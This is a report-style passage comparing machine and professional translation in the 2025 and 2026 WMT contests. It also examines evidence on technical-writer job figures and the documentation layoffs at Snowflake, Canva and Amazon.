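LLMs are now also used to judge translations. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement on where errors occur is significantly higher among people than between LLMs and people. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that a purpose-built AI evaluator finds errors as well as experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. So a good AI judge seems possible, but an ordinary chatbot's assessment of a translation is weaker evidence than a professional's.

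### Why a sentence can tie and a document lose

Suppose a professional makes a serious mistake in one sentence out of 100, and a machine in two. Someone who compares single sentences will nearly always find both versions correct and rate them equal. But in a document of 100 sentences, the professional has a 37% chance of making no serious mistake (0.99^100) and the machine 13% (0.98^100).

Some errors appear only across sentences. A Spanish pump manual might call the same valve *válvula* on one page and *llave* on another. Either word is acceptable alone, but a technician may go looking for two parts. A pronoun, a joke or a level of formality can also depend on something ten paragraphs earlier. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 professional translators, seven of whom described reading the whole text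 before they started translating, to learn its terms and tone.

In 2018 Microsoft researchers made the first well-known claim of parity, announcing that their system matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Samuel Läubli and colleagues then undermined that claim by showing translators the same output. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. Both findings are now dated, because current models read a whole document before translating it. Some models still had trouble translating whole documents in 2025, though. Kocmi and colleagues got GPT-4.1 to translate 97% of the test material as whole documents, but Claude 4 managed only 68% and DeepSeek-V3 57%. Many models lost the paragraph breaks, so the test's organisers gave them the rest one paragraph at a time.

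A tie can also come from a scoring method too coarse to detect differences. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of scoring the same eight systems. The conference's own ratings put seven of them in one group, with no significant differences. A finer method, which scores accuracy and fluency separately and grades errors on five levels, split the eight into seven groups.

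### The 2025 results

The 2025 contest covered 60 systems, including 24 LLMs and online services that the organisers added. The organisers deliberately chose difficult news, speech and social media texts. People judged 16 language pairs, and professional agencies supplied human translations for 15 of them. Judges scored these alongside the machine translations. The last two rows use MQM, where scores closer to zero are better.

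| Translation | Human | Best machine | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Translators |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Translators |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Translators and linguists |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | Translators and linguists |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | Paid online crowd |
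| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Paid online crowd |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Paid online crowd |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Paid online crowd |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Paid online crowd |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Paid online crowd |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | University annotators |
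| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | University annotators |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | University annotators |
| Japanese to Chinese | −3.5 | −4.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Translators |
| English to Korean | −1.9 | −2.5 (Shy-hunyuan-MT) | Translators |

The human translation ranked first alone in five language pairs, tied for first in Korean, and ranked below at least one machine in nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, equalled or beat it in ten. A much smaller model, Algharb, also beat the human translation in Chinese. It is adapted from an open model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

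The human version came first or tied for first in five of the six language pairs judged by professional translators or linguists, but in only one of the nine judged by a paid crowd or university annotators. That one was Egyptian Arabic, which is partly a special case because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead. Translators may be better at noticing what a colleague got right, or they may share the colleague's habits. The languages also differ, since there is less Icelandic and Estonian text to train machines on than Russian or German. The table cannot separate these explanations, but the split between judges is a reason not to treat "beat the human in nine pairs" as the verdict of professionals.

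Some of the individual results are also fragile. Czech to German and English to Czech each had only one annotator. For Serbian, a researcher with translation experience checked the crowd workers' scoring and found that they had missed made-up words and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher rescored 40 documents, and Gemini still scored higher than the human translation. The researcher also marked passages that were natural and idiomatic and kept the meaning. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation, 3.5% in Gemini's, and around 1% or less in GPT-4.1's and Claude 4's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the most, at 5.7%, but also made many grammatical errors.

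Kocmi and colleagues caution that the agencies' translations, though done by professionals, were not necessarily checked as thoroughly as a sworn translation or a published book would be. A system that outperforms them would not necessarily outperform a translator working with a reviser, but it may outperform something close to what many clients buy.

Speech was the hardest kind of text, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes in them. In Estonian, the best system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction.

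### The 2026 results

According to WMT, the organisers of the 2026 contest planned to introduce side-by-side human evaluation, in which judges directly compare translations of the same text. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes this method. The organisers also added instructions on tone, glossaries and file formats. There were now two human entries, one that translators wrote from scratch and one that they made by post-editing a machine's draft.

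Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the results from the published ratings, which cover 48 systems. Human translation from scratch came first. Post-editing by professionals came eighth, behind six machine systems, if every passage counts equally, but second if every document does. The rankings differ because judges rated each transcript of speech as one passage, while a software document could contain up to 37.

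The human lead over the best machines is probably small. It can be estimated indirectly from Kanojia and colleagues' own entry, which judges scored alongside both groups. The entry scored 5.7 points below human translation from scratch on the passages they shared. In the six language pairs with human versions, it averaged about 5.3 points below the mean of the six strongest machine systems, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. That puts the translators about half a point ahead out of 100. If every document counts equally, the gaps are 11.3 and about 8.8 points, and the lead grows to around 2.5. The estimate is rough because judges scored both the entry and the human translation on only about half of the passages in those pairs.

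Human translators may not have regained ground between 2025 and 2026, because the set of language pairs with a human translation changed. Only six of the sixteen pairs had one in 2026. In three of those, English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the human translation had also come first in 2025. English to Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, where the human translation had lost in 2025, no longer had one.

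An AI judge produced very different results for the same contest. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an LLM to rank the systems without a reference translation. Post-edited translation had the best average rank, 1.3, while translation from scratch averaged 13.3. One explanation from FACET's developers is that such a judge gives higher ranks to translations that stay close to the structure of the original and lower ranks to those that make freer choices. The human scores fit that explanation. If it is right, a company that used an LLM to pick its best translators would reward those who change the machine's draft least.

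On Slator's podcast, Tom Kocmi, the contest's lead author, called claims of human parity unreliable. The 2025 and 2026 results support the narrower claim that the best models are about as good as one professional working without a reviser when translating news, software text and similar material between languages with plenty of training data. On such material, judges often cannot tell which translation is better.

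### Languages with little training data

Machine translation quality varies among small languages. Judges rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with little training data, slightly above the human translator. In Icelandic, the same model scored ten points below the human translator.

In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the best system scored only 9.8 out of 100 and the professional translation 9.6. Systems often wrote Swahili instead. The judges also agreed with each other less on Maasai than on any other language. Either the agency's translation was bad, or its translators and the judges had different ideas of correct Maasai. The near-tie is not evidence that machines match professionals, because both translations may have been unusable.

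A more dangerous version of the Swahili problem appeared when Kanojia and colleagues had automatic programs choose the best translation of each document from their pool of models. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in another language, mostly Ukrainian. The programs had chosen fluent text in the wrong language over a correct translation. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for the wrong language. Without such a penalty, a company that publishes whatever passes an automatic quality check could send Russian instructions to Kazakh readers while its own quality figures looked fine.

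The 2026 contest had no human translations for its pairs with Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, so its results don't show how close machines are to professionals in those pairs.

### Novels, contracts and medical leaflets

Fiction received the highest scores of any text type in 2025, which surprised the organisers. The best system reached 98.6 in Serbian. But the English story came from an amateur fiction site, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. They also suspect that annotators who look for errors give top marks to an error-free translation, even if it loses the author's voice.

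*AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) compared professional English translations of 15 acclaimed French, Polish and Japanese novels from 2025 and 2026 with translations from a multi-step LLM pipeline. Using recent books reduced the risk that a model had already seen the English version. The study had readers go through passages of about 8,000 words for pleasure, and also had readers compare the two versions closely. Readers preferred the human translations overall, but the machine translations got higher automatic scores. The strength of readers' preference depended more on the book than on the language.

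The sample was small, with 15 readers in total and two for each book. Readers also tended to prefer the version they believed to be human. They may have recognised the better translation and assumed it was human, or they may have liked a text more because they thought a person had written it. In the second case, part of the human advantage would come from reputation.

An abstract from the 2026 conference of the European Association for Machine Translation reports that AI translations are also more alike than human ones. Literary translators have long feared this. A test that compares one machine version with one human version cannot detect this similarity.

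*AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)* (Briva-Iglesias and Dogru, 2025) compared five systems' translations of a 537-word contract and a short news item from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. Evaluators with more than ten years of translation experience rated accuracy and fluency from 1 to 4. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, came first in five of the six comparisons based on these ratings. Its accuracy in Catalan was 3.94, against 3.56 for Google Translate. But automatic scores put Google Translate first in seven of twelve comparisons.

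Having several AI agents translate, review and edit in turn, as an agency's staff would, used five to fifteen times as much computing and rarely helped. The raters scored only machine translations, so although a score of 3.94 shows that an experienced translator found little wrong in one short contract, it doesn't show that the machine translated as well as an experienced translator would.

In 2021, Breena Taira and colleagues found that Google Translate kept the overall meaning of 94% of an American emergency department's discharge instructions when translating them into Spanish, but only 55% when translating into Armenian. Today's models are far better, so these percentages are out of date, but the gap is still a good reason for hospitals not to assume that a tool that works in Spanish also works in Armenian.

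### What the errors look like

| Kind of error | Original | Translation | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | Take one tablet once a day | Tome una tableta once al día | Software left "once" in English, and *once* is Spanish for eleven |
| Wrong term | HIP's asthma program | asma de la cadera | HIP is a health insurance plan, but the Spanish means asthma of the hip |
| Lost ambiguity | Remove the filter from the pump and clean it | Retire el filtro de la bomba y límpielo | In English "it" could be either part, but *lo* can only be the filter |
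| Flattened style | T'es fatigué, toi? | Are you tired? | The French shows that a man is being addressed, and informally |

The label and filter examples are invented. *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) quotes the other two. Victoria Livingstone, a former translation proofreader, found the asthma error in a client's document. When she tried the phrase again in 2025, ChatGPT translated it correctly. She also tried a public notice that asked viewers to imagine water pollution as "rubber duckies". ChatGPT translated the ducks literally, though a Mexican colleague had found that bizarre because the toy isn't an icon in Mexico. They had settled on "toys".

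The French line comes from the literary translator Daniel Hahn. The characters in the novel he was translating had spoken to each other formally until then, so the informal *toi* shows that their relationship has changed. English has no equivalent, so a translator has to show the change elsewhere in the dialogue.

Better models have mostly dealt with the first two kinds. The filter example is harder because the information is missing from the text. A translator who notices the problem can email the manufacturer. A machine has to produce a sentence, so it picks one reading, and the Spanish technician can't tell that the original was ambiguous.

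### Errors that read well

Twenty years ago, readers could tell from clumsy grammar that a machine had produced a text and that they should not rely on it. Current models write just as smoothly when they are wrong as when they are right, as Olga Beregovaya told Chain of Thought about less common languages, so readers can find errors only by comparing the translation with the original.

Professionals miss these errors too. The computational linguist Alon Lavie told Slator's podcast that even human evaluators overlook errors, and that different evaluators overlook different ones. Post-editors in the 2026 contest may have done the same. Judges marked fewer errors per passage in post-edited translations than in translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). That would be expected if post-editors fixed awkward phrases but missed some fluent mistranslations.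 The difference in major errors is small, and judges did not score the two kinds of translation on exactly the same passages.

These errors also become more expensive to find as machines improve. Suppose a reviser charges $40 an hour and checks 1,000 words in that time. If the machine makes one serious error per 1,000 words, the client pays $40 for each error found. If it makes one per 10,000 words, the client pays $400, because the reviser still has to read everything. Each remaining error is as harmful as before, but checking looks like worse value every year.

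### Three reasons a person still does the work

Machine translation still does worse than professionals at some tasks. The clearest cases in the contests are Icelandic and Estonian, speech with poor transcripts, and novels whose readers care about the prose. It also does worse at jobs that depend on asking the client a question, at least until the software can ask. Better models would close these gaps, and they are already doing so language by language.

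Other tasks require a person to take responsibility for the translation's accuracy. US immigration authorities require a full English translation of any foreign-language document, with the translator's signed statement that it is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate it. Spain's foreign ministry appoints sworn translators, whose translations have official status. The US health department's 2024 rule against discrimination in health care requires programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex, technical or not meant literally.

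EU law is stricter in that all its language versions are equally authentic, as the EU's Court of Justice held in the CILFIT case in 1982. A mistake in the Estonian version is therefore a mistake in the law, and lawyer-linguists at the Parliament and the Council check the versions against each other. The Finnish and EU respondents in *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* also questioned whether language models can develop new terminology. Someone with the authority to do so has to choose a new legal term in Finnish.

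Better models would not remove this second reason, because a machine cannot sign a certificate or lose a licence. Legislators, courts and insurers could remove it by accepting unsigned translations. But the current rules protect less work than they appear to, because neither requires anyone to translate from scratch. The health rule requires review, and the immigration rule requires a signature from a competent person. If a translator can responsibly sign a machine's draft after twenty minutes instead of translating for three hours, most of the paid time disappears even though the rule remains in force. Most of the translators in Chechelnitsky and colleagues' interviews accepted software on roughly these terms, as a tool for a trained person who can check the result.

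The third reason is that the buyer wants a human author. A reader may want to know that a person thought about each line of a poem, just as some people want a handmade table. An advertiser may want a named writer's judgement. Better models do not remove this reason, but they could weaken it by making human and machine translations impossible to tell apart, which would leave buyers dependent on honest labels.

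The buyer also matters. Readers of a romance series may prefer a human translator, but the publisher places the order, and Harlequin's French translators lost their contracts. In advertising, where transcreation seemed to need a human author, orders fell after ChatGPT's release.

Some translation jobs have all three kinds of protection. Machines cannot translate a court document in Maasai, and even if they could, a person would have to certify the translation. None of the three protections is strong for a press release in Spanish.

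### Good enough without being equal

Buyers who only need a publishable text can replace translators with machines well before the machines translate as well. One of the 2026 European conference abstracts defines a publishable translation as one with no major or critical errors, meaning errors that a person must correct before release. If both the machine's version and the translator's meet that standard, the translator can charge more only if the buyer is willing to pay for the extra quality.

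Machine translation costs far less than professional translation. Kocmi and colleagues spent $251 on translating the main 2025 test set with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and $32 with GPT-4.1. By their word counts, that is more than a million words across all the languages. At $0.10 a word, translators would have charged over $100,000. Only a buyer who cared a great deal about quality would pay several hundred times as much for ten more points on a quality scale, and few would do so for a product list.

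The Google Translate study of American cities fits this account, since it covers years when professionals were clearly better than machine translation. Judging by the contests, buyers may now lose no quality by choosing machine translation in languages such as Russian and Serbian.

Buyers who never learn of the errors in a translation have no reason to go back to paying professionals. The argument that poor translations will eventually cost buyers money and bring them back therefore holds only for errors that somebody notices. A shop whose Spanish page says "asthma of the hip" will hear about it from customers. But if a manual tells the technician to clean the wrong part, the pump fails months later and the manufacturer probably blames the technician.

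## Technical writers: job figures and reported layoffs

There is less evidence on technical writers than on translators. The freelance platform studies mostly covered other kinds of writing, which leaves an official US job count and press reports about a few companies that cut their documentation teams.

### An official count that jumps around

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts technical writers separately, while it counts translators together with interpreters. Each edition of its occupational handbook starts a ten-year forecast from a new count.

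| Starting year | Jobs | Expected openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50,100 | 4,100 |
| 2024 | 56,400 | 4,500 |
| 2025 | 46,400 | 3,200 |

According to these figures, the occupation gained 6,300 jobs (13%) in one year and lost 10,000 (18%) in the next. Chatbots could draft documentation in all three years, so they cannot explain a rise followed by a fall. The bureau estimates the total from sample surveys, which include few people from so small an occupation. Sampling error or a change in method probably accounts for much of the movement.

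Technical writer jobs fell 7.4% between 2023 and 2025, somewhat more than the 5.6% fall for interpreters and translators. This two-year comparison may be the fairest reading of the table, but the result depends heavily on the years chosen, because the number of jobs rose sharply in 2024 and then fell sharply in 2025.

The forecast for technical writers has also worsened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 4% growth from 2023 to 2033, and now expects 1% from 2025 to 2035. It is not clear that AI caused the drop, since the bureau's explanation has hardly changed. Both editions warn, in the same words, that AI tools may slow growth by making writers more productive. Between the two editions, the forecast for all occupations fell from 4% to 3%, and the forecast for media and communication workers fell from 3% to zero, so the drop for technical writers was no larger than for similar occupations.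 The older forecast put the number of technical writing jobs at 52,100 in 2033, and the newer one puts it at 46,700 in 2035. More of that difference comes from the lower starting number of jobs than from the lower growth rate.

Annual openings fell by 900 between the 2023 and 2025 editions, and slower growth explains only about 160 of that. As with translators, nearly all openings come from replacing people who leave. The bureau now expects fewer departures, partly because there are fewer writers and partly because it expects a smaller share of them to leave each year. The lower departure rate accounts for about half of the drop, and it is weak evidence of how much documentation companies want.

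### Pay and job titles

Median pay for technical writers fell from $91,670 in May 2024 to $90,390 in May 2025, while the median for all workers rose by 3%. The other pay figures rose. The threshold for the best-paid tenth went from $130,430 to $145,270, and the threshold for the lowest-paid tenth also increased. Median pay rose by between 3.5% and 12.4% in the five large employing industries for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists medians.

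The 1.4% drop in the national median is poor evidence that writers have become cheaper to hire, because that median can fall even while medians in the main industries rise. The five industries employ a little over three-quarters of technical writers. In 2024 all five had medians below the national one, so the remaining writers must have earned a good deal more. If some of those well-paid jobs disappeared, or the 2025 sample included fewer of them, the national median would fall without any employer cutting pay.

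The industry shares imply that the number of technical writers in the information industry, which includes software publishers, rose from about 5,500 in 2023 to 6,000 in 2025, while the number in professional and technical services fell from about 20,000 to 18,100. Software publishers were among the first companies to adopt AI, so if AI were simply replacing technical writers, we would expect losses there first. But the figures are rough, many software businesses are classified under professional services, and the best-known American cut came in 2026, after the latest count.

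People can also drop out of the count of technical writers because their work changes. Khan (2026), in *The 2026 tech writer layoffs*, describes a market in which general "technical writer" posts at large companies are shrinking while employers look for "content engineers", who test AI-generated documentation and catch its mistakes. The bureau classifies people by what they do, so a writer who takes such a job may be counted under another occupation. Khan gives no counts of vacancies, and the article appeared on the site of Hackmamba, an agency that sells documentation written by people and runs a job board.

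None of these figures has a comparison group, so they cannot show what caused the fall. The company cases give more direct evidence of causes, although they involve far fewer people.

### Snowflake

Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, cut about 70 jobs in March 2026, mainly in its documentation team, according to DigitalToday. DigitalToday cites a Business Insider report of 20 March. TMCnet's *Snowflake Fired Every Technical Writer It Had* (2026) instead reports that the company cut the whole department, and credits the first report to Benzinga, a financial news site.

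LatestLY reported that Snowflake did not disclose how many people it had cut. Briefly's *Snowflake makes cuts as part of 'targeted adjustments' to the company's strategy*, a summary of the Business Insider article, quotes the company as saying the cuts would "align our teams with Snowflake's long-term strategy". In the quoted sentences, Snowflake also promises more investment in staff and customer support, and does not mention AI.

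The claim that the writers trained their replacement comes from accounts attributed to former employees. The fullest is AI Productivity's *Snowflake Cut 47 Technical Writers After They Spent Months Training AI*. It describes an eight-month process that included recordings of writers' screens as they worked and six weeks of sessions in which senior writers explained their research methods and editorial judgement. According to the article, three contractors in Poland then took over the work of 47 people in California. It also quotes the phrase "human redundancy achieved" from internal meeting notes.

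The article names none of the employees and does not explain how it obtained the notes. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that the company claimed "300% efficiency gains", which means at most that each person does four times as much work. At that rate, the work of 47 people would still require about 12. Three people would be enough only if each did nearly 16 times as much, engineers took over some of the writing, or the company stopped producing some of its documentation.

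Khan and TMCnet repeat the story of the handover, but neither is an independent source. TMCnet's article also recommends documentation software, and Khan's employer benefits if companies regret replacing writers. The figures of 47 and 70 could both be right if the smaller one covers a single office. Recording how experts work and feeding the recordings to an AI system is technically plausible, and nothing in the public record rules out that it happened, but the claim is still an allegation.

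The claim about which tool replaced the writers is also doubtful. KORE1, a recruitment firm, cites Benzinga for the claim that an internal initiative called Project SnowWork was absorbing their work. Snowflake (2026) announced SnowWork on 18 March, a day before the date KORE1 gives for the cut. It described SnowWork as a tool to help business users with everyday work and was releasing it as a research preview to a limited set of customers. A product at that stage is unlikely to have been used to write a large company's manuals, although Snowflake could have used the same models internally.

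Snowflake reported product revenue of $1.23 billion for the quarter before the cut, up 30% from a year earlier. Its net loss for the full year was $1.33 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Snowflake delivers strong Q4 amid data, AI demand*. Descriptions of a profitable company casually discarding its writers are therefore wrong about the profit. But no collapse in sales forced the decision, since product revenue growth rose to 34% in the next quarter.

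When executives discussed staffing on Snowflake's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, chief executive Sridhar Ramaswamy said that with the company's own AI tools, support engineers were handling 25% more cases each. He said the tools had also automated more than 100 workflows in finance, marketing, sales and human resources in a matter of weeks. He did not list documentation among the areas affected. Because Snowflake sells AI, it would have had good reason to say so if its software had replaced a whole department, though perhaps less reason two months after bad publicity about it.

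### Canva

Canva, a Sydney design software company, is the clearest case. It made ten of its twelve technical writers redundant on 28 March 2025, according to Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* (2025), which credits the Australian Financial Review. Several of the writers then updated their LinkedIn profiles to say their jobs had ended.

A Canva spokesperson confirmed that the company had laid off technical writers. ChannelNews' *Canva Lays Off Technical Writers Amid AI Push* reports that the company said it was changing its approach to fit how its engineering teams create and maintain documentation. Nine months earlier, the founders had told staff to use AI wherever they could. City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate* links the layoffs to that instruction, explaining that developers would use AI to write and maintain the documentation themselves. It adds that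 Canva never presented the change as a way to save money.

GitLab, where developers also write the first draft, keeps technical writers to review it. Canva kept two people. Whether AI displaced the other ten depends on how much time Canva's engineers now spend on documentation. Ten writers work about 18,000 hours a year in total. If 1,000 engineers each spent an extra 20 minutes a week on documentation, their hours would add up to nearly as many, and the work would have moved to better-paid people without shrinking. Canva has published nothing on this, so it is unclear whether its case is displacement or reorganisation.

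Canva was not short of money when it cut the ten writers. It claims revenue of $4 billion for 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so even if each writer cost $200,000 a year, the saving was about 0.05% of revenue. The cut also broke with the company's recent policy. Burton and Confino (2023) reported in *The $26 billion design startup Canva refuses to conduct layoffs* that Canva's head of people had said the company had no plans to lay off any employees and would move them into new roles instead.

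In autumn 2026 Canva told its staff that 1,271 of them, or 22%, would have to change roles, relocate or leave. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* describes this as the first round of job cuts since the company began in 2013, so the earlier cut of ten technical writers was apparently too small to count as a round. Companies that get no press coverage could cut documentation teams of this size without appearing on any list of layoffs.

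### Amazon

Amazon's cuts were much larger, but the number of technical writers who lost their jobs is unknown. In June 2025 chief executive Andy Jassy warned that generative AI could reduce staffing. A month later the company cut hundreds of jobs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, after what it called "a thorough review of our organization" (FOX 13 Seattle, *Amazon cuts hundreds of jobs in AWS cloud division*, 2025). In October 2025 it announced about 14,000 corporate redundancies, around 4% of its white-collar workforce (Roytburg, *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, 2025). It announced another 16,000 in January 2026.

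There is little evidence that technical writers specifically were affected. Khan reports that filings in Washington state list "technical, support, and content functions" among those affected, which could include technical writers or many other jobs. Glassdoor's *Technical writer jobs being replaced by AI (LLMs)* (2025) is a one-star review of AWS, posted in December by an anonymous reviewer who claimed to be a senior technical writer there. It is weak evidence because such reviews are easy to write and hard to check.

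If only 0.3% of the 30,000 people Amazon cut in these rounds were technical writers, it would have laid off 90 technical writers, more than Snowflake and Canva did together.

Jassy warned about AI in June, but when an analyst asked whether AI or money was behind the later cuts, he attributed them to culture, according to Khan. Particle.news' *Amazon Completes AWS Layoffs After Generative AI Efficiency Warning* reports that AWS sales rose 17% to $29.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025. In March 2026 The Information found that AWS was developing AI to automate work in sales, business development and other groups where it had recently laid off hundreds of people or more. In those groups, at least, the company seems to have cut staff first and built much of the automation afterwards.

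### Testing the cover story

None of these three employers publicly blamed AI for dismissing its writers, so they fit poorly with the sceptics' argument that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Canva came closest, but it was talking about its engineers. The workers and the press said AI took the jobs. Atlassian and Block fit the argument better, since both cited a shift to AI when they cut 10% and 40% of their staff, respectively, early in 2026, according to DigitalToday.

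A company's silence does not prove that AI was the real cause either. Several other causes are possible, and they should leave different traces.

| Cause | Who loses jobs | Who does the writing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the writing | Mainly writers, even at growing companies | AI, with a few people checking |
| The company hired too many people in the pandemic | Most teams, especially those that grew fastest | The remaining writers |
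| The company needs money for AI | Whichever teams save the most money | Fewer people, or nobody |
| Managers have to meet a headcount target | Teams they think they can do without | Engineers, contractors or nobody |

Pandemic over-hiring explains little of the layoffs at Canva or Snowflake. Canva's workforce grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 during the pandemic and kept growing afterward. The 22% in The Information's report implies a staff of nearly 5,800 by 2026. Snowflake was still adding about 400 people a quarter in early 2025, well after the hiring boom ended. Over-hiring is a better explanation for Amazon's layoffs. McGraw Hill's *Amazon Layoffs* (2026) puts corporate layoffs under Jassy at 57,000, 27,000 of them before October 2025.

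The need to pay for AI is a plausible explanation for large layoffs but not for small ones. Suppose each employee costs $200,000 a year in salary, benefits and shares. Amazon would save $6 billion a year by cutting 30,000 jobs, a useful sum for a company that had committed about $10 billion each to data centre projects in four states, as Fortune (2025) reported. Atlassian would save $320 million a year by cutting 1,600 jobs. Snowflake would save $14 million a year by cutting 70 writers, little more than 1% of the average annual cost of the five-year, $6 billion contract it signed with AWS in the same quarter.

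However, Snowflake is replacing staff with computing more generally. Its finance chief, Brian Robins, told investors in May that AI was raising productivity through "slower hiring and more cloud spend". The company added 190 employees that quarter, but only 17 of them did not come from an acquisition. If those are net figures, Snowflake cut about 70 people, mostly from documentation, while its other teams grew by roughly 90, excluding the acquisition. General cost-cutting would have spread the losses more evenly.

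Snowflake had already laid off other staff for different reasons related to AI. Its chief information officer, Mike Blandina, said he had a headcount target for the end of 2026 and made all the cuts needed to reach it on 15 January, according to The State of AI. He wanted to push his software engineers to use AI tools, which older engineers had resisted. KORE1 reports that earlier rounds hit sales staff hardest and estimates that the company has cut roughly 700 people since 2024, a figure Snowflake has not confirmed.

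Blandina's account suggests that AI can combine with other causes, as when managers have to meet a headcount target and their beliefs about AI help them decide whom to lay off. A documentation team is an easy choice for a manager who thinks a chatbot can write manuals, whether or not it can. On this account, the writers would have lost their jobs because of AI even though it was not the reason for the cuts, and a survey that asked employers for a single cause would misrepresent what happened. Khan points out that no company has claimed its documentation will improve as a result.

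Marketing hiring at the largest technology companies fell far more sharply than engineering hiring, according to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire reported in *Marketing Hiring Down 36% At Big Tech, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). AI writes code at least as well as it writes marketing copy, so AI's ability to do the work does not by itself explain the difference. One possible explanation is that companies want more software when it becomes cheaper to make, but have little use for more marketing copy or manuals than they already publish. Technical writers are probably closer to marketers in this respect, though the SignalFire figures do not cover them.

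### Evidence that could separate the causes

Internal documents would be the most useful evidence of why companies cut jobs, because they record a company's reasons before anyone has to defend them in public. Reuters used such documents to report that Meta's leaders had decided to cut the size of teams by 60% because of AI, before chief executive Mark Zuckerberg changed his mind, as Klaric (2026) recounts in *The Pulse*. The notes that AI Productivity quotes would be equally valuable if a reporter could verify them.

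If Snowflake's AI system was already producing publishable pages before March 2026, it is fair to say that AI replaced the writers. If the company built the system afterwards, as AWS seems to have done in its sales teams, it cut the jobs because it expected AI to replace the writers.

Outsiders could investigate part of this without leaked information. Some software companies keep their documentation in public repositories, which record who changed each page and when. A researcher could compare the year before a layoff with the year after it, checking how many pages changed, how soon after each product release, and whether engineers, contractors or an automated account made the changes. Doing the same for similar companies that kept their writers would provide the missing comparison group. Job advertisements would also help, because a company that rehires writers a year later has found that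 it still needs them.

The Society for Technical Communication, which certified technical writers in the United States, closed in 2025. The bureau's handbook still named its certification in April 2025, but the August 2026 edition names no association. The closure is weak evidence about jobs, because a society can run out of money while its members stay employed. But the society was an obvious body to collect accounts from the former writers at Snowflake and Amazon of how they lost their jobs, as the French translators' association did when Harlequin dropped its translators.

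## What AI can and cannot do in technical documentation

Canva is trying to manage with two technical writers instead of twelve. Whether a company can do that depends on which parts of the job AI can do. The evidence on translation is only a partial guide, because a translator starts with a finished text. A reviser can check a Spanish pump manual line by line against the English original, but the writer of the original had to find out how the pump behaves, what goes wrong with it and what buyers already know. Only the engineers knew some of that.

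AI does much better at reference text, such as a list of a program's commands and settings, than at guides that take a new customer through a task. Reference text describes what is already in the code, but a guide also depends on facts that may not be written down anywhere.

### Finding out what changed

In software, the code is the most complete record of what is new. Johnson, who documents programming interfaces at Google, generates the reference pages from the source code himself and compares them with the previous set to find every field that engineers have added or altered. An LLM can summarise the differences.

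*ReleaseEval* (Meng, Ren and Visser, 2025) tested how well language models write release notes, using 94,987 real ones from 3,369 software projects. The models worked from developers' short messages about each change, from the same messages arranged to show how the changes fit together, or from the changed code itself. They beat older software in all three tests but still struggled when they had only the code. *SmartNote* (2025) presents a tool that combines the code with developers' messages and descriptions and leaves out minor changes. It ranked first for completeness and organisation in evaluations by the team that built it, and human judges also found its notes the clearest.

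The changed lines of code show what engineers did, which may differ from what the company decided to release. Because of this difference, Johnson's script announced a feature that was still in preview. He could only answer "Well, probably" when a product manager once asked him whether his release notes were accurate.

### Asking the people who know

Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Set of Eyes*, interviewed 31 experienced technical writers about how they get documentation right. The facts the writers needed were spread among developers, product managers, testers and support staff. Developers often mentioned in passing something essential that they had left out of the specification because they thought it was obvious, and the writer had to notice it and ask more. Writers also argue with developers about what to include. One said that engineers want to explain every button they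 made, while she cares about how the user gets a task done.

An LLM that reviews a draft cannot easily tell what is missing, because it has only the text in front of it. One writer said that LLMs call a page complete when they have no idea what is missing. Of the 31 writers, 25 described LLM feedback as unreliable. Part of the problem is that many companies do not let writers give a chatbot their internal tickets and customer data. A company can solve that by connecting an approved AI system to its records, and the system could then find facts that somebody has written down.

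AI could also send engineers questions, but they might ignore them, as they often ignore questions from writers. Seventeen writers said that colleagues put their own work first, and writers have no authority to make them answer. One writer posts unanswered questions in a channel with about 150 colleagues, including senior managers, so that everyone can see who is holding up the release. Software could post the same reminders, but some of the writers' success in getting answers depends on working relationships they have built over years.

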